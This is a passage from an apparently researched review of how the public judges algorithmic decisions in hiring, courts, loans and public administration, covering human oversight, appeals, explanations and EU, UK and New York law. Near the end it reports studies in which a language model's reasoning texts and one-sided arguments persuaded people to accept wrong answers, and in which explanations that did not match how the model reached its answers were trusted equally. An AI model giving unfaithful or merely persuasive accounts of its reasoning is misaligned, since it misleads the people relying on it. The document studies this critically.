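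Some evidence suggests that people value human oversight for reasons other than accuracy. Participants in the survey by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach rated full automation less favourably even after adjustment for perceived accuracy, and British respondents did not seem to value administrators mainly as a safeguard against inaccurate software. But neither result shows whether people want someone to be responsible for the decision, want to be treated with respect, or hope that a human will show mercy. An experiment could test the role of responsibility by keeping the decision fully automated and telling only some participants that a named official must answer for every result. If this closed the gap in acceptance between automated and human decisions, responsibility would explain the gap.

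Even if people want a responsible person, a token reviewer may not be one, because responsibility usually requires the power to have acted differently. The public can blame a reviewer who could not have refused to sign, but that reviewer did not make the decision.

The blame may also fall on the wrong person. After the wrongful arrest in Detroit, the police chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed the investigation. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. They had investigated badly, but the department's leaders had chosen to use a system that, by the chief's account, was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that human oversight shifts responsibility in this way from the people who choose and design a system to the staff who operate it, and that this would be a problem even if the staff were good at catching errors.

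The appeal to responsibility therefore justifies a reviewer who has the power, information and time to reach a different decision. It also justifies holding senior officials responsible for the system as a whole, which does not require a signature on every case. Green proposes that an agency should have to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, show evidence that its form of human oversight works, and win public approval before using it. That would put responsibility on the people who choose the system. But advance approval does not correct a mistake in a particular claimant's case, and she would still need someone she could explain it to.

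## The right to be heard, to opt out and to appeal

A claimant who thinks an algorithm has misjudged her, or will, needs a way to object. A hearing lets her speak before the decision, an opt-out lets her have a human decide from the start, and an appeal lets her demand a review afterward. She decides whether to appeal, whereas the agency arranges human oversight itself, and she may never learn whether anyone looked at her case.

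People know different amounts about their case depending on which right they use. At a hearing, they can add facts missing from their file, but they have to guess which ones the algorithm will count. When they opt out, they give up a result they have not seen, which might have been better than the human's. When they appeal, they already know the result, so they appeal only if they dislike it. Few people complain that a bank lent them too much, for example, so appeals mostly correct decisions that were too harsh.

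### Correcting errors or showing respect

People may value these rights, like other fair procedures, because they correct errors or because they show respect. The first explanation draws on the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker, who argued in 1975 that people want a say in a procedure because it gives them some control over the outcome. Tyler and Allan Lind developed the second, that a fair procedure matters because it treats people as members of the community whose views count. Lind and two colleagues found in 1990 that people rated a procedure as fairer when they were given a chance to speak, even if it came too late to change the decision.

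The two accounts make different predictions about how much people value the right to appeal when a system errs more often. Suppose an employer's software wrongly rejects 10 of every 100 qualified applicants, and appeals would reverse half of these rejections. Appeals would then correct five errors, or 15 if the software wrongly rejected 30 applicants. Someone who values appeals only for the errors they correct should value the right three times as much in the second case, while someone who wants the employer to answer her objection has no reason to value it more. Most earlier experiments kept the error rate fixed, so their results could not distinguish between the two accounts.

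### What job seekers chose

Wang and colleagues varied the procedure and the error rate independently. Around June 2026 they recruited 1,919 job-seeking Americans, three-quarters of whom said an AI had evaluated them before. Each saw eight pairs of hiring systems, chose the one in each pair they would rather be evaluated by, and rated how acceptable each system was.

The systems differed in six ways. The AI decided alone, screened applicants before a human chose among those who passed, or made suggestions to a human who decided. The system wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. The other four differences were whether it offered a meaningful explanation, a human evaluation from the start (the opt-out), a human review after a rejection (the appeal) and an independent audit for bias.

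Compared with the AI deciding alone, having a human decide raised a system's chance of being chosen by 28.7 percentage points when the AI made suggestions and by 25.7 points when it did the screening. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised it by 28.5 points. The table shows each feature's effect and how much it changed as the system became less accurate.

| Feature | Effect on choice (points) | Change in the effect as wrongful rejections rise from 10% to 30% | 90% confidence interval for the change |
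|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement (both forms) | 27.2 | −4.6 | −6.7 to −2.5 |
| Appeal | 15.6 | +0.1 | −2.0 to +2.2 |
| Opt-out | 12.9 | +0.5 | −1.6 to +2.6 |
| Explanation | 12.8 | +1.0 | −1.1 to +3.0 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 | +1.2 | −0.9 to +3.2 |

On these averages, a system in which a human decides but which wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants is about as attractive as an AI that decides alone and wrongly rejects 10%. Choosing the human system over the AI would mean wrongly rejecting 20 more of every 100 qualified applicants. An employer could also make a fully automated system about as attractive as one with a human decision-maker by adding both an appeal and an opt-out, if the effects of the two can be added together.

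The average preference for human involvement was probably shared by most respondents, not driven by a minority with strong views. About 77% chose systems with a human more often than systems without one, although this figure is imprecise because each person made only eight choices. People who had been evaluated by an AI before liked human involvement about as much as everyone else.

### Testing for the absence of a change

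Applicants valued appeals almost exactly as much when the system rarely erred as when it often did. A difference that is not statistically significant may still be real if the sample is too small to detect it, so Wang and colleagues used an equivalence test to look for evidence that the difference was negligible.

They decided in advance that a change of less than 5 points in either direction would not matter. A feature passed if they could reject both the hypothesis that its value rose by 5 points or more and the hypothesis that it fell by 5 points or more. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −5 and +5. Appeal, the opt-out and the audit passed, as did explanation in a separate analysis. Appeal and the opt-out would have passed even with a limit of 3 points.

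The five-point limit is a matter of judgement. It is about a third of the value of an appeal but nearly three-quarters of the value of an audit, so the test is less informative about audits.

A rough calculation suggests that the error-correction account fits the result for appeals poorly. Applicants valued a cut of 20 percentage points in wrongful rejections at 28.5 points of choice, or about 1.4 points per percentage point. At that rate, an appeal that reversed half of all wrongful rejections should have been worth about 7 points with the most accurate system and 21 with the least accurate, a rise of 14. The observed rise was 0.1, and the confidence interval excludes anything above 2.2. Under this account, even a rise of 2.2 would mean that appeals reversed only about 8% of wrongful rejections. Yet applicants valued an appeal at 15 points even when the system wrongly rejected only 10%,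 slightly more than the calculation gives for eliminating those errors altogether.

The value applicants placed on human involvement did not rise with the error rate. It was 28.5 points at a 10% error rate, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%. The drop at 30% was not significant under a different statistical model, so it is weak evidence that people lose faith in human involvement when a system performs badly. Applicants also preferred, by 3 points, having a human decide after AI suggestions rather than after AI screening. This preference did not grow with the error rate, even though only the first arrangement lets a human see the applications that the AI would reject.

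### Other explanations of the flat result

Applicants may value appeals partly because they show respect, but other explanations would fit the same pattern. Wang and colleagues note that when an employer's software often errs, people have a greater need for an appeal but may also doubt that it would work well, and the two effects would cancel out. People may also take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is more accurate than its stated error rate suggests.

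Another possible explanation is the survey format. Respondents compared two columns in which half the rows read "available" or "not available", and some may have preferred the column with more rights in it. They noticed the error rate, as 92% correctly recalled that it varied and it strongly affected their choices, but they may not have worked out how often they would need an appeal. The British respondents in the survey by Horvath and colleagues also valued human involvement about equally, regardless of the system's other flaws.

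An experiment could separate these motives by telling applicants how often appeals succeed. If they valued an appeal that reversed 2% of rejections as highly as one that reversed 50%, correcting errors could not be their main reason for wanting it. Wang and colleagues told respondents only that a review was available. Every system they tested also had at least 10% wrongful rejections, so the results do not show whether people would want an appeal against software that almost never errs.

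The choices were also hypothetical, and respondents could not reject both systems. The rights took no effort to use, whereas a real appeal takes time and may fail. Wang and colleagues recruited respondents through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, so the sample does not represent all job seekers. Job seekers can often apply elsewhere, unlike benefits claimants or defendants.

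The survey also asked two general questions about employers that use AI in hiring. Respondents' agreement that such employers have the right to decide this way averaged 2.85 on a five-point scale, slightly below the midpoint, while their intention to apply averaged 3.24. The two answers were strongly correlated, but respondents seemed more willing to apply than to approve. An employer that judged its system's legitimacy by the number of applications would therefore overestimate how legitimate applicants think it is. The legitimacy question concerned AI hiring in general, so it cannot show whether adding an appeal makes a system seem more legitimate. The eight choices show only that an appeal makes a system more attractive than its rival.

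### A hearing before a robot judge

Unlike an appeal, a hearing before a machine gives someone no human listener. In their experiments on robot judges, Chen and colleagues tested whether such a hearing affects perceived fairness. They surveyed 1,710 Americans in September 2020 and 5,086 in March 2021, with samples chosen to match the national population. Each participant read one story about a man called John Smith, who always lost. In 2020 he was seeking a refund for a 2,500-dollar camera, bail on a drugs charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. In 2021 every story concerned bail.

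Participants read that either a human or an algorithm, both described as highly competent, made the decision. Some read that Smith had a hearing. When the algorithm decided, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words so that the algorithm could evaluate his credibility and emotions. Others read that he had no hearing. The decision was also either easy to follow, with a flowchart that showed anyone how much each factor mattered, or too complex to describe simply. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

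In 2021, the algorithm lowered the rating by 0.58, a hearing raised it by 0.29 and an interpretable decision raised it by 0.30. The 2020 results were similar, and the effects did not differ significantly by type of case.

| | No hearing | Hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Human judge | 4.59 | 4.95 |
| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 |

A hearing alone did not raise the algorithm's rating to that of a human judge who held no hearing. The two were rated equally only when the algorithm offered both a hearing and an interpretable decision and the judge offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this algorithmic offsetting. It requires the algorithm to offer more than the judge does, because hearings and interpretable decisions raise the judge's rating too. That could be realistic where courts are too busy to hear everyone, since a computer can hold any number of hearings at little cost.

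Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between the value of a hearing before a human and before an algorithm. However, in 2021 a hearing added 0.36 to the human's rating and 0.23 to the algorithm's, and in 2020 the difference was larger (0.47 against 0.13). They ran no equivalence test, and the 2021 figures are compatible with a hearing before a machine being worth either much less than one before a person or the same. People saw some value in speaking to a machine, but the experiments do not establish that it is as good as speaking to a judge.

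The experiments also do not show why hearings help. Participants read that the hearing gave the decision-maker information about Smith's credibility, so they may have thought it made the decision more accurate. Chen and colleagues analysed a separate question, why people rated the algorithm as less fair than the human. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the difference and beliefs about thoroughness for 27%, while the sense that Smith had a chance to make his case accounted for 2%. These shares assume that nothing else influenced both the beliefs and the fairness ratings, a strong assumption that the researchers could not test.

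The fieldwork ended before most people had talked with a chatbot. People who have since argued with one may expect a machine to give them a better or worse hearing than Smith's. Chen and colleagues also warn that an institution could exploit these results by offering long hearings that never change the outcome. Such hearings would be like token human review.

### Contesting a refused loan

*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) compared appeals with human oversight. Its 267 participants read about Kim, who applied online for a bank loan to pay for either a house or a holiday and was turned down a few hours later. The bank explained the decision in only some versions. In some versions the algorithm worked alone, while in others a bank employee checked the cases where the algorithm's confidence was low.

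Kim could do nothing about the refusal, object and send more information to the same system, or object and ask a different person to make a new decision. Participants rated the procedure as clearly fairer when Kim could contest the refusal, and the two ways of contesting it did not differ significantly. Human oversight of the original decision made no detectable difference. Yurrita and colleagues also used a statistical method that can weigh evidence for the absence of an effect, and found moderate support for oversight having no effect.

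Most of the improvement came from one of the seven questions in the fairness rating, about whether Kim could have the decision corrected. Participants who had just read that Kim could appeal would naturally say so. On other questions the right to appeal helped less. On a scale from −3 to +3, ratings of whether Kim had a voice in the process rose from −1.84 with no appeal to −0.81 when Kim could object and −0.65 when a new person would decide. Ratings of Kim's influence over the outcome stayed between −1.2 and −1.7 in all three cases, so even with an appeal, participants did not think Kim had much of a say.

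Participants valued the appeal no more when the bank explained its decision than when it didn't. Yurrita and colleagues had expected explanations to matter, because a person needs grounds to contest a decision. Without an explanation, Kim knew which facts the bank had asked for but not how it had used them, and so would have had little idea what to object to. Like the job seekers, the participants apparently valued having an appeal without considering how useful it would be.

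### Why the studies disagree about human involvement

Human involvement was the most valued feature in the hiring experiment but made no difference in the loan experiment. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because their respondents had to choose between systems and were told who decided, whereas Kim's bank employee only supervised. An employee who checks only the uncertain cases may never have seen Kim's application, so participants had little reason to think that a person had considered it.

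Seeing two systems side by side probably also matters. A job seeker who compares a human decision with an automated one notices the difference, while a participant who reads about a single bank has to imagine the alternative. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because each participant in the 2026 court experiments also saw only one arrangement, and even a brief review by a judge, who formally decided every case, improved fairness ratings. The results seem most consistent with people caring more about whether a human decides their own case than about whether a human oversees the system.

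The loan experiment was also small. Its 267 participants were divided among 24 versions of the story, about 11 to each, so it could have missed a modest benefit of oversight.

The result for appeals fits an earlier loan experiment by Henrietta Lyons and colleagues (2022). Wang and colleagues report that rejected borrowers in that experiment cared more about the type and speed of the review than about who carried it out. In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) examined why people generally prefer human reviewers to algorithmic ones. They proposed that people want control over the decision to improve their chances of a favourable result, and think humans are easier to influence than algorithms. People with a stronger desire for control over their lives did have a stronger preference for human reviewers.

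Wanting a second chance is different from wanting respect or wanting errors corrected. Someone the bank rightly refused has no error to correct but may still hope to persuade a sympathetic reviewer. This motive also fits the hiring results. Most job applicants are rejected however accurate the software is, so they may value a second chance about as much when the software is accurate as when it isn't. If this is why people want appeals, their enthusiasm does not show that appeals improve decisions.

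A human reviewer does not always help the applicant. *Second Opinions* uses data from LendingClub, an American lender that selected some borrowers at random for verification, which allowed a person to review the algorithm's decision. These borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates than others with identical credit profiles. The reviewers' adjustments also improved on the algorithm's predictions of who would default, so the reviewers seem to have spotted real risks. Verification is not an appeal, since the borrowers did not ask for it. But the result shows that a human can be harsher than an algorithm and also more accurate, unlike the amateur reviewers in the Zurich experiment.

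### Whether appeals help in practice

None of these experiments on hiring, courts and loans measured how many mistakes an appeal corrects. People have often had poor experiences with real appeal systems. Sarah Myers West, who studied content moderation on social media, found that most of the platforms let users contest the removal of a post, but users complained of unclear instructions, appeals that were never answered or resolved, and having no human to contact. Yurrita and colleagues report that when Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues tested different designs for appeals against content moderation in 2020, none made users think the process was fairer.

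Users may have learned from such experiences that appealing to a platform achieves little. The participants who read about Kim had no experience with the fictional bank and could assume that its appeal process worked, and job seekers in the hiring experiment were in a similar position. People who value a right to appeal may therefore be assuming that the process is good, and they could value the right less after using a bad one.

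An appeal corrects a mistake only if the person affected suspects one, knows how to object, and reaches a reviewer who has the information and the power to change the result. Some people drop out at each stage. Suppose software wrongly rejects 100 of 1,000 qualified applicants. If 20 of them appeal and half succeed, the error rate falls from 10% to 9%. The ten who win gain a lot, but the other 90 remain wrongly rejected, and those who gave up are likely to include people with the least time or confidence.

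An agency can help people who don't appeal by learning from the appeals that succeed. If it finds that the algorithm regularly gets one kind of case wrong, it can correct the rule and reopen similar decisions. To do this, it needs to record why appeals succeed. People who appeal are not typical. A region with few appeals may have accurate decisions, or its claimants may not know their rights. The number of older Australians who have asked for a review of their care assessment, about 800, is therefore a poor measure of how many assessments are wrong.

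### Legal rights

European law already gives people some of these rights, though mostly against decisions that no human makes. Article 22 of the European Union's 2016 General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. For contracts and consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions, for example about state benefits, must provide its own suitable safeguards.

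Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so it does not apply if an official makes a real decision with the algorithm's advice. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union closed one gap by ruling, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 requires providers to design high-risk systems, which include some recruitment software, so that people can oversee them. Article 26(2) requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An applicant cannot use either article to make a human reconsider her case, but under Article 86 she can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a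 decision that significantly affects her, and of the main elements of that decision. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most duties on high-risk systems of this kind, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened the rule on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows organisations to make significant decisions by purely automated means in more circumstances, with stricter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell people about such decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result, so the change mainly weakens the right to avoid an automated decision.

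New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, applies to automated tools for hiring and promotion. Employers that use these tools must commission an independent bias audit and notify candidates of the tools' use. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but the city's rules do not require employers to provide one.

| Provision | What the person can demand | What the organisation must do |
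|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No solely automated decision, with exceptions; under some of them, human intervention, a chance to give her view and a way to contest | Provide these safeguards |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26(2) | Nothing directly | Make human oversight possible and assign competent people to it |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Give the explanation |
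| UK Act of 2025 | Human intervention, a chance to comment and a way to contest | Inform people about significant automated decisions |
| New York City Local Law 144 | An alternative process, which the employer may refuse | Commission a bias audit and notify candidates |

New York thus requires the feature that job seekers valued least, the audit, and leaves the opt-out, which they valued nearly twice as much, to the employer's discretion. That is a reason to add a right to opt out, but not to drop the audit. A rejected applicant sees only her own rejection, so she cannot tell whether the software rejects women twice as often as men. An audit can show this, and it protects people who would never think of appealing.

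The European rights have the opposite weakness, because each person has to know enough to use them. As Yurrita and colleagues point out, the GDPR gives people an explicit right to contest an automated decision but no explicit right to an explanation of it. Someone may therefore have the right to object without knowing what to object to.

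## Transparency, reasons and explanations

To contest a decision, a person has to know something about how the authority made it. Transparency can mean disclosing that the authority used an algorithm, how the algorithm works, how well it performs, or why the authority decided the person's case as it did.

Suppose a German local authority refuses Ms L. a place for her three-year-old daughter at three bilingual daycare centres near her home.

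| Disclosure | What Ms L. might read | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| That an algorithm was used | A machine made this decision without human involvement | Ask for a human to look at her case |
| How it works | The system considers free places at the chosen centres on the date the parent wants | Decide whether the rule is sensible |
| How well it performs | Officials rechecked 100 refusals and reversed four | Estimate the chance of a mistake |
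| Why it decided this case | None of her three centres has a free place | Ring the centres and check |

The error rate is fictional. The other examples paraphrase letters in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* by Henning and Langenbach (2024).

An authority can make one kind of disclosure without the others. It could publish its source code without telling an applicant why she was refused, or give her a precise reason without mentioning that software produced the refusal.

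Experiments on transparency usually test only one or two of the four kinds of disclosure, so their results can differ without conflicting. Bansak and Paulson's respondents compared error rates, whereas the flowchart in the robot-judge experiments showed how the system worked. Wang and colleagues offered job seekers a "meaningful explanation" of the decision, under the label "Transparency". An agency that reads that transparency increases trust therefore needs to know which disclosure the researchers tested.

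### Reasons in an official letter

European law gives some people a right to an explanation but does not specify what form it should take. In an experiment reported in May 2024, Henning and Langenbach compared several forms of explanation using a sample of 4,250 Germans, recruited to match the population by age, gender and education.

Every participant read three refusal letters. One was to Ms L., one to an Afghan asylum seeker who wanted to move from a reception centre in Cologne to one in Hamburg, where his sister lived, and one to a business psychology graduate who had applied for a master's degree in psychology. Half the participants read letters signed by an official named Meyer, and the other half read unsigned letters that described the decision as fully automated.

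Participants also saw one of five levels of explanation. Some letters contained only the refusal, some added that the decision followed the applicable regulations, and some set out the general criteria. The other two versions also applied the criteria to the person. A causal explanation gave the fact that led to the refusal, such as the lack of free places at Ms L.'s three centres. A counterfactual explanation described what would have changed the result. For example, Ms L. could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away.

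Participants rated how fair each decision was and how appropriately the authority had treated the applicant, both from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. Without reasons, human decisions scored 3.22 and automated ones 2.66. The table shows how much each kind of reason raised these scores, and the human–AI fairness gap that remained.

| Reasons in the letter | Rise for human decisions | Rise for automated decisions | Remaining gap |
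|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.56 |
| Reference to the regulations | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| General criteria | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Criteria and counterfactual explanation | 0.74 | 1.10 | 0.21 |
| Criteria and causal explanation | 0.82 | 1.22 | 0.17 |

The rises are adjusted for case type and participants' characteristics, while the gaps are simple differences, so the columns do not match exactly.

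Reasons about the individual case helped both human and automated decisions, but they helped automated ones more and closed well over half of the gap between them. A signature may already suggest that someone looked at the file, whereas an automated letter gives the reader no such sign until it mentions her circumstances. This explanation fits the common worry that machines overlook what is particular about a person, but the experiment did not test it.

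The gap was negligible for the university application (0.06 to 0.08) but remained for daycare (0.26 to 0.36). Henning and Langenbach treat it as effectively closed in the asylum case because the difference was not statistically significant. However, at 0.18 to 0.22, it was about as large as the average across all three cases, so the test may have been too weak to detect it.

Some of the improvement had little to do with information. Stating that a decision followed the applicable regulations raised ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points, although this is true of any lawful decision and so tells the applicant nothing. When an official refused the university applicant, this statement raised ratings as much as an explanation of her own case did, and more than the general criteria did. Henning and Langenbach suggest that the criteria, which were much longer in that letter than in the other two, may have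 overloaded readers.

Usefulness to the applicant did not seem to matter much either. The asylum seeker's counterfactual explanation was that the authority would have approved his request if his wife or minor child, rather than his sister, had lived in Hamburg. He could not act on this, but participants on average rated this letter the highest of the five.

All three refusals followed from one clear fact. When a model combines hundreds of weak signals, there may be no such fact, or there may be many equally good counterfactuals. A truthful explanation could also reveal that the model relied on something the law forbids. German administrative law exempts some automated decisions from the usual duty to give reasons, although reasons made the most difference for these decisions in the experiment.

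### Explaining the decision or opening the algorithm

*Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested whether people trust an algorithmic decision more when the government explains it or makes the algorithm accessible to outsiders. It used two scenarios: a refused visa, where officials have little discretion, and a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have a lot.

Grimmelikhuijsen found that explanation had a stronger effect on trust than access to the algorithm. Part of the effect extended to trust in the human decision-maker, so people may also trust an agency's staff less when its algorithm is unexplained. But the effects differed between the study's two scenarios, and Grimmelikhuijsen concluded that they were not robust across contexts.

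In *A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025) repeated the test in China. Explanation again increased trust, and transparency had larger effects where officials had more discretion. Access to the algorithm also affected trust, although it had done little in the original study. The two studies cannot show whether this difference comes from the country, the time or the way each team presented the algorithm. Both measured trust, and a person may trust a decision-maker more without being willing to abide by its decision.

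Even the kind of explanation may not matter. In *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) studied software that advises people who use online police services. One of their two experiments, with 1,005 participants, included explanations that told people specifically how to get the result they wanted. They concluded that explanations in any form strengthened trust and trusting behaviour, perhaps because people could see that the government had made an effort. That could also explain why an empty reference to the regulations improved the German letters.

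*Explaining Algorithms* (Boulu-Reshef and Louafi, 2026) tested explanations of how systems work in general. It surveyed representative samples in France, Germany and Italy about six systems in areas including finance, health, employment and public services. Adding a plain explanation to a neutral description made people modestly more willing to delegate decisions to the system, mainly by improving their attitude to it and less by changing their beliefs about it. Worries about privacy remained.

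### Reasons without full disclosure

Some scholars argue that an authority can gain perceived legitimacy by justifying its decisions and need not open the whole process to the public. Full transparency would mean publishing how officials set the system's goals, the data and code that programmers used, and the records of its use. They give several reasons to think this could reduce public confidence:

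- Officials who deliberate in public may avoid asking basic questions or changing their minds, and so choose a worse system.
- Most people cannot understand the code, and a mass of documents makes the few useful facts harder to find.
- Real decision-making is often messy, so people who see it may be disappointed.
- People who already distrust the authority may suspect that the published code is not the code in use.

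A short justification gives people the grounds for a decision and the name of whoever is responsible, which is usually enough for them to form an opinion and complain. Officials who know they will have to justify a decision have a reason to think it through first. Giving reasons also shows respect, which can help people accept a decision that goes against them. On this view, auditors and researchers should still have access to the code, because they can use it to improve the system.

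The German and Dutch experiments support the claim that justifications work, but they do not show that full disclosure does harm. The Chinese replication suggests that access can sometimes help.

An obvious objection is that an authority could invent respectable reasons after the fact. Defenders of the argument reply that private and public behaviour differ less than the public imagines. Lobbyists in the European Union, for example, have to present serious arguments even behind closed doors. But lobbyists face listeners who can question their claims and remember if they were false. A claimant usually has only the refusal letter, and the software that writes it may have no access to the calculation behind the decision.

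### Accuracy before interpretability

Some accurate systems are too complex for anyone to explain. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies of what people want in that case, with 2,475 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read that an AI is explainable if someone can describe in non-technical terms how it reaches its decisions. They saw no explanations, so the studies measure how much people care that an explanation is possible.

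In the first study, 170 people rated the importance of explainability for 20 uses of AI. The median rating was 5 out of 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising photographs. Whether the AI made the decision or only recommended one had no significant effect. People rated explainability as more important when the stakes were higher and when the AI allocated something in short supply, such as vaccines.

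Another study tested whether people would still want explanations from a more accurate system. A representative sample of 261 Americans considered systems that were 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% accurate, for purposes such as hiring and reviewing insurance claims. On average, participants rated the importance of explainability at least 3.72 out of 5 at every level of accuracy, and their ratings fell only slightly as accuracy rose.

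The result changed when participants had to trade accuracy against explainability. They placed a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average they favoured accuracy, and more strongly when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce. People also care most about explanations in these situations, so high stakes seem to make both qualities more important, but accuracy more so.

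The preference for accuracy was modest. Among the 1,344 Americans in the larger of the two slider studies, the average response was about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, and stakes and scarcity had very small effects. The weak preference is surprising because a completely inaccurate system would be useless. Participants may have read the slider as a general statement of values. Nussberger and colleagues also point out that their definition of accuracy mentioned mistakes, which may have made accuracy seem more important.

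People ranked these qualities similarly in later studies that gave them more concrete choices. In June 2026 job seekers valued an explanation about as much as a cut of nine percentage points in wrongful rejections. German respondents who compared algorithms for use in policing and in health care gave up transparency for small gains in effectiveness. Members of citizens' juries, who hear evidence and discuss it before reaching a view, put accuracy first in health care, but elsewhere they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy. They thought explanations would help people improve their chances next time and help officials find bias.

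An agency may not have to choose between accuracy and interpretability, because a simple model is sometimes as accurate as a complex one. It may also exaggerate how complex its system is. Nussberger and colleagues describe a case in which administrators received Covid-19 vaccines before frontline health workers. Officials blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it was a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand.

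### Openness that changes little or lowers ratings

Governments often offer a general assurance that their AI is ethical, which is vaguer than any of the four disclosures. Researchers in Belgium tested such assurances with three hypothetical government projects, for maintaining roads, detecting tax fraud and managing crowds at events. Information about legal, ethical and technical safeguards had little or no effect on citizens' trust. Interviews with non-governmental organisations suggest one reason. The interviewees rarely assessed individual projects, generalising instead from well-known scandals. If citizens do the same, information about one project's safeguards would do little to change their trust.

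Other disclosures lower ratings. In the German experiment, participants rated a decision 0.42 points less fair on average when the letter described it as automated and had no signature. An agency could therefore get better ratings by sending letters signed by an official and not mentioning the software it uses. Publishing performance figures can also lower ratings, as it did for the organisation whose error rates differed between groups.

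Good reasons can more than make up for the loss from disclosing that a decision was automated. An automated letter with a causal explanation scored about 3.9, compared with 3.2 for a signed letter without reasons. But a signed letter with the same explanation scored about 4.0, so even an agency that gives reasons loses a little by disclosing the automation. Agencies therefore have an incentive to hide it, which is an argument for requiring disclosure.

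### Explanations that persuade without informing

An explanation can help people recognise a good decision, or it can just make any decision more convincing. Researchers can distinguish these effects by including wrong decisions. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion and could then switch. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read a text explanation switched from a wrong choice to the AI's correct one 76.7% of the time, and to the AI's wrong suggestion almost as often (73.3%). People with experience of AI were less easily persuaded and somewhat more discerning, switching to the AI's correct suggestion 51.1% of the time and to its wrong one 36.9% of the time.

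In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied explanations of answers from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They gave 125 high school graduates eight difficult problems in maths, physics and chemistry, along with the AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right. The problems were too hard for most participants to solve, so their position was similar to that of a claimant who cannot check an agency's calculation.

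Each participant saw one of five versions. The percentage of wrong answers accepted is worked out from the researchers' other figures.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the AI's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| The AI's full reasoning text | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
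| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues found that an argument for an answer raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong ones by five. The argument therefore carried some information, although they conclude that such arguments and full reasoning texts are persuasive but not informative. With only 25 people in each group, a difference of five points could easily be chance. The results still give little support for explanations, because participants who read a one-sided argument accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Only arguments both for and against the answer noticeably lowered acceptance of wrong answers, and that difference could also be chance.

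Explanations that improve decisions may not be popular. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which 48 people made parole decisions with help from an AI. A visual display of the AI's bias led to fairer decisions than AI help without an explanation, or no help. The display did not significantly reduce over-reliance on the AI, and participants found the platform harder to use. Designers who relied on a satisfaction survey might have removed the display.

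### A plausible but false explanation

Suppose Ms L.'s letter gives a lack of free places at her three centres as the reason for her refusal, and this explanation is false. One of the centres may have a free place, and the software has the wrong figure. Or all three may be full, but the software never checked and refused her because it gives low priority to parents who work from home.

If a centre has a free place, Ms L. has lost it by mistake, and a convincing letter makes her less likely to find out. If all three centres are full, she has lost nothing, and the letter contains a good reason to refuse her, which a defender of justifications could say is all she is owed. But the letter still misleads everyone else about how the authority makes decisions. Next month the software will refuse another parent who works from home, even if her chosen centre has room.

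In both cases, the wording is the same as in a truthful letter, so Ms L. and anyone who rated it in a survey would find it equally fair. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated a language model's answers as equally trustworthy whether or not its explanations matched how it had reached those answers. Officials can also give reasons that were not their real ones, so a signature from Meyer would not solve the problem.

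Acceptance therefore measures how convincing an explanation is, and can't show whether it is true. To check that, an agency can compare the reason with the facts by asking the centres whether they are full, or rerun the case with one detail changed. If the letter says that Ms L. would have received an offer from a centre further away, the agency can add such a centre with a free place to her application and see whether the software makes the offer.

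To find out whether explanations help the people who receive them, an agency would have to test them on both correct and mistaken decisions. Good explanations should make people more willing to accept the correct decisions and less willing to accept the mistaken ones. Overall acceptance might rise, fall or stay the same, depending on how many decisions were wrong. There would be more appeals from people the software had wrongly refused and fewer from the rest.

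## Trust in the institution and how attitudes change

A claimant who cannot check the reason given in a decision letter has to decide whether to believe the institution that sent it. People therefore judge the institution using an algorithm as well as the algorithm itself, and they usually know the institution much better.

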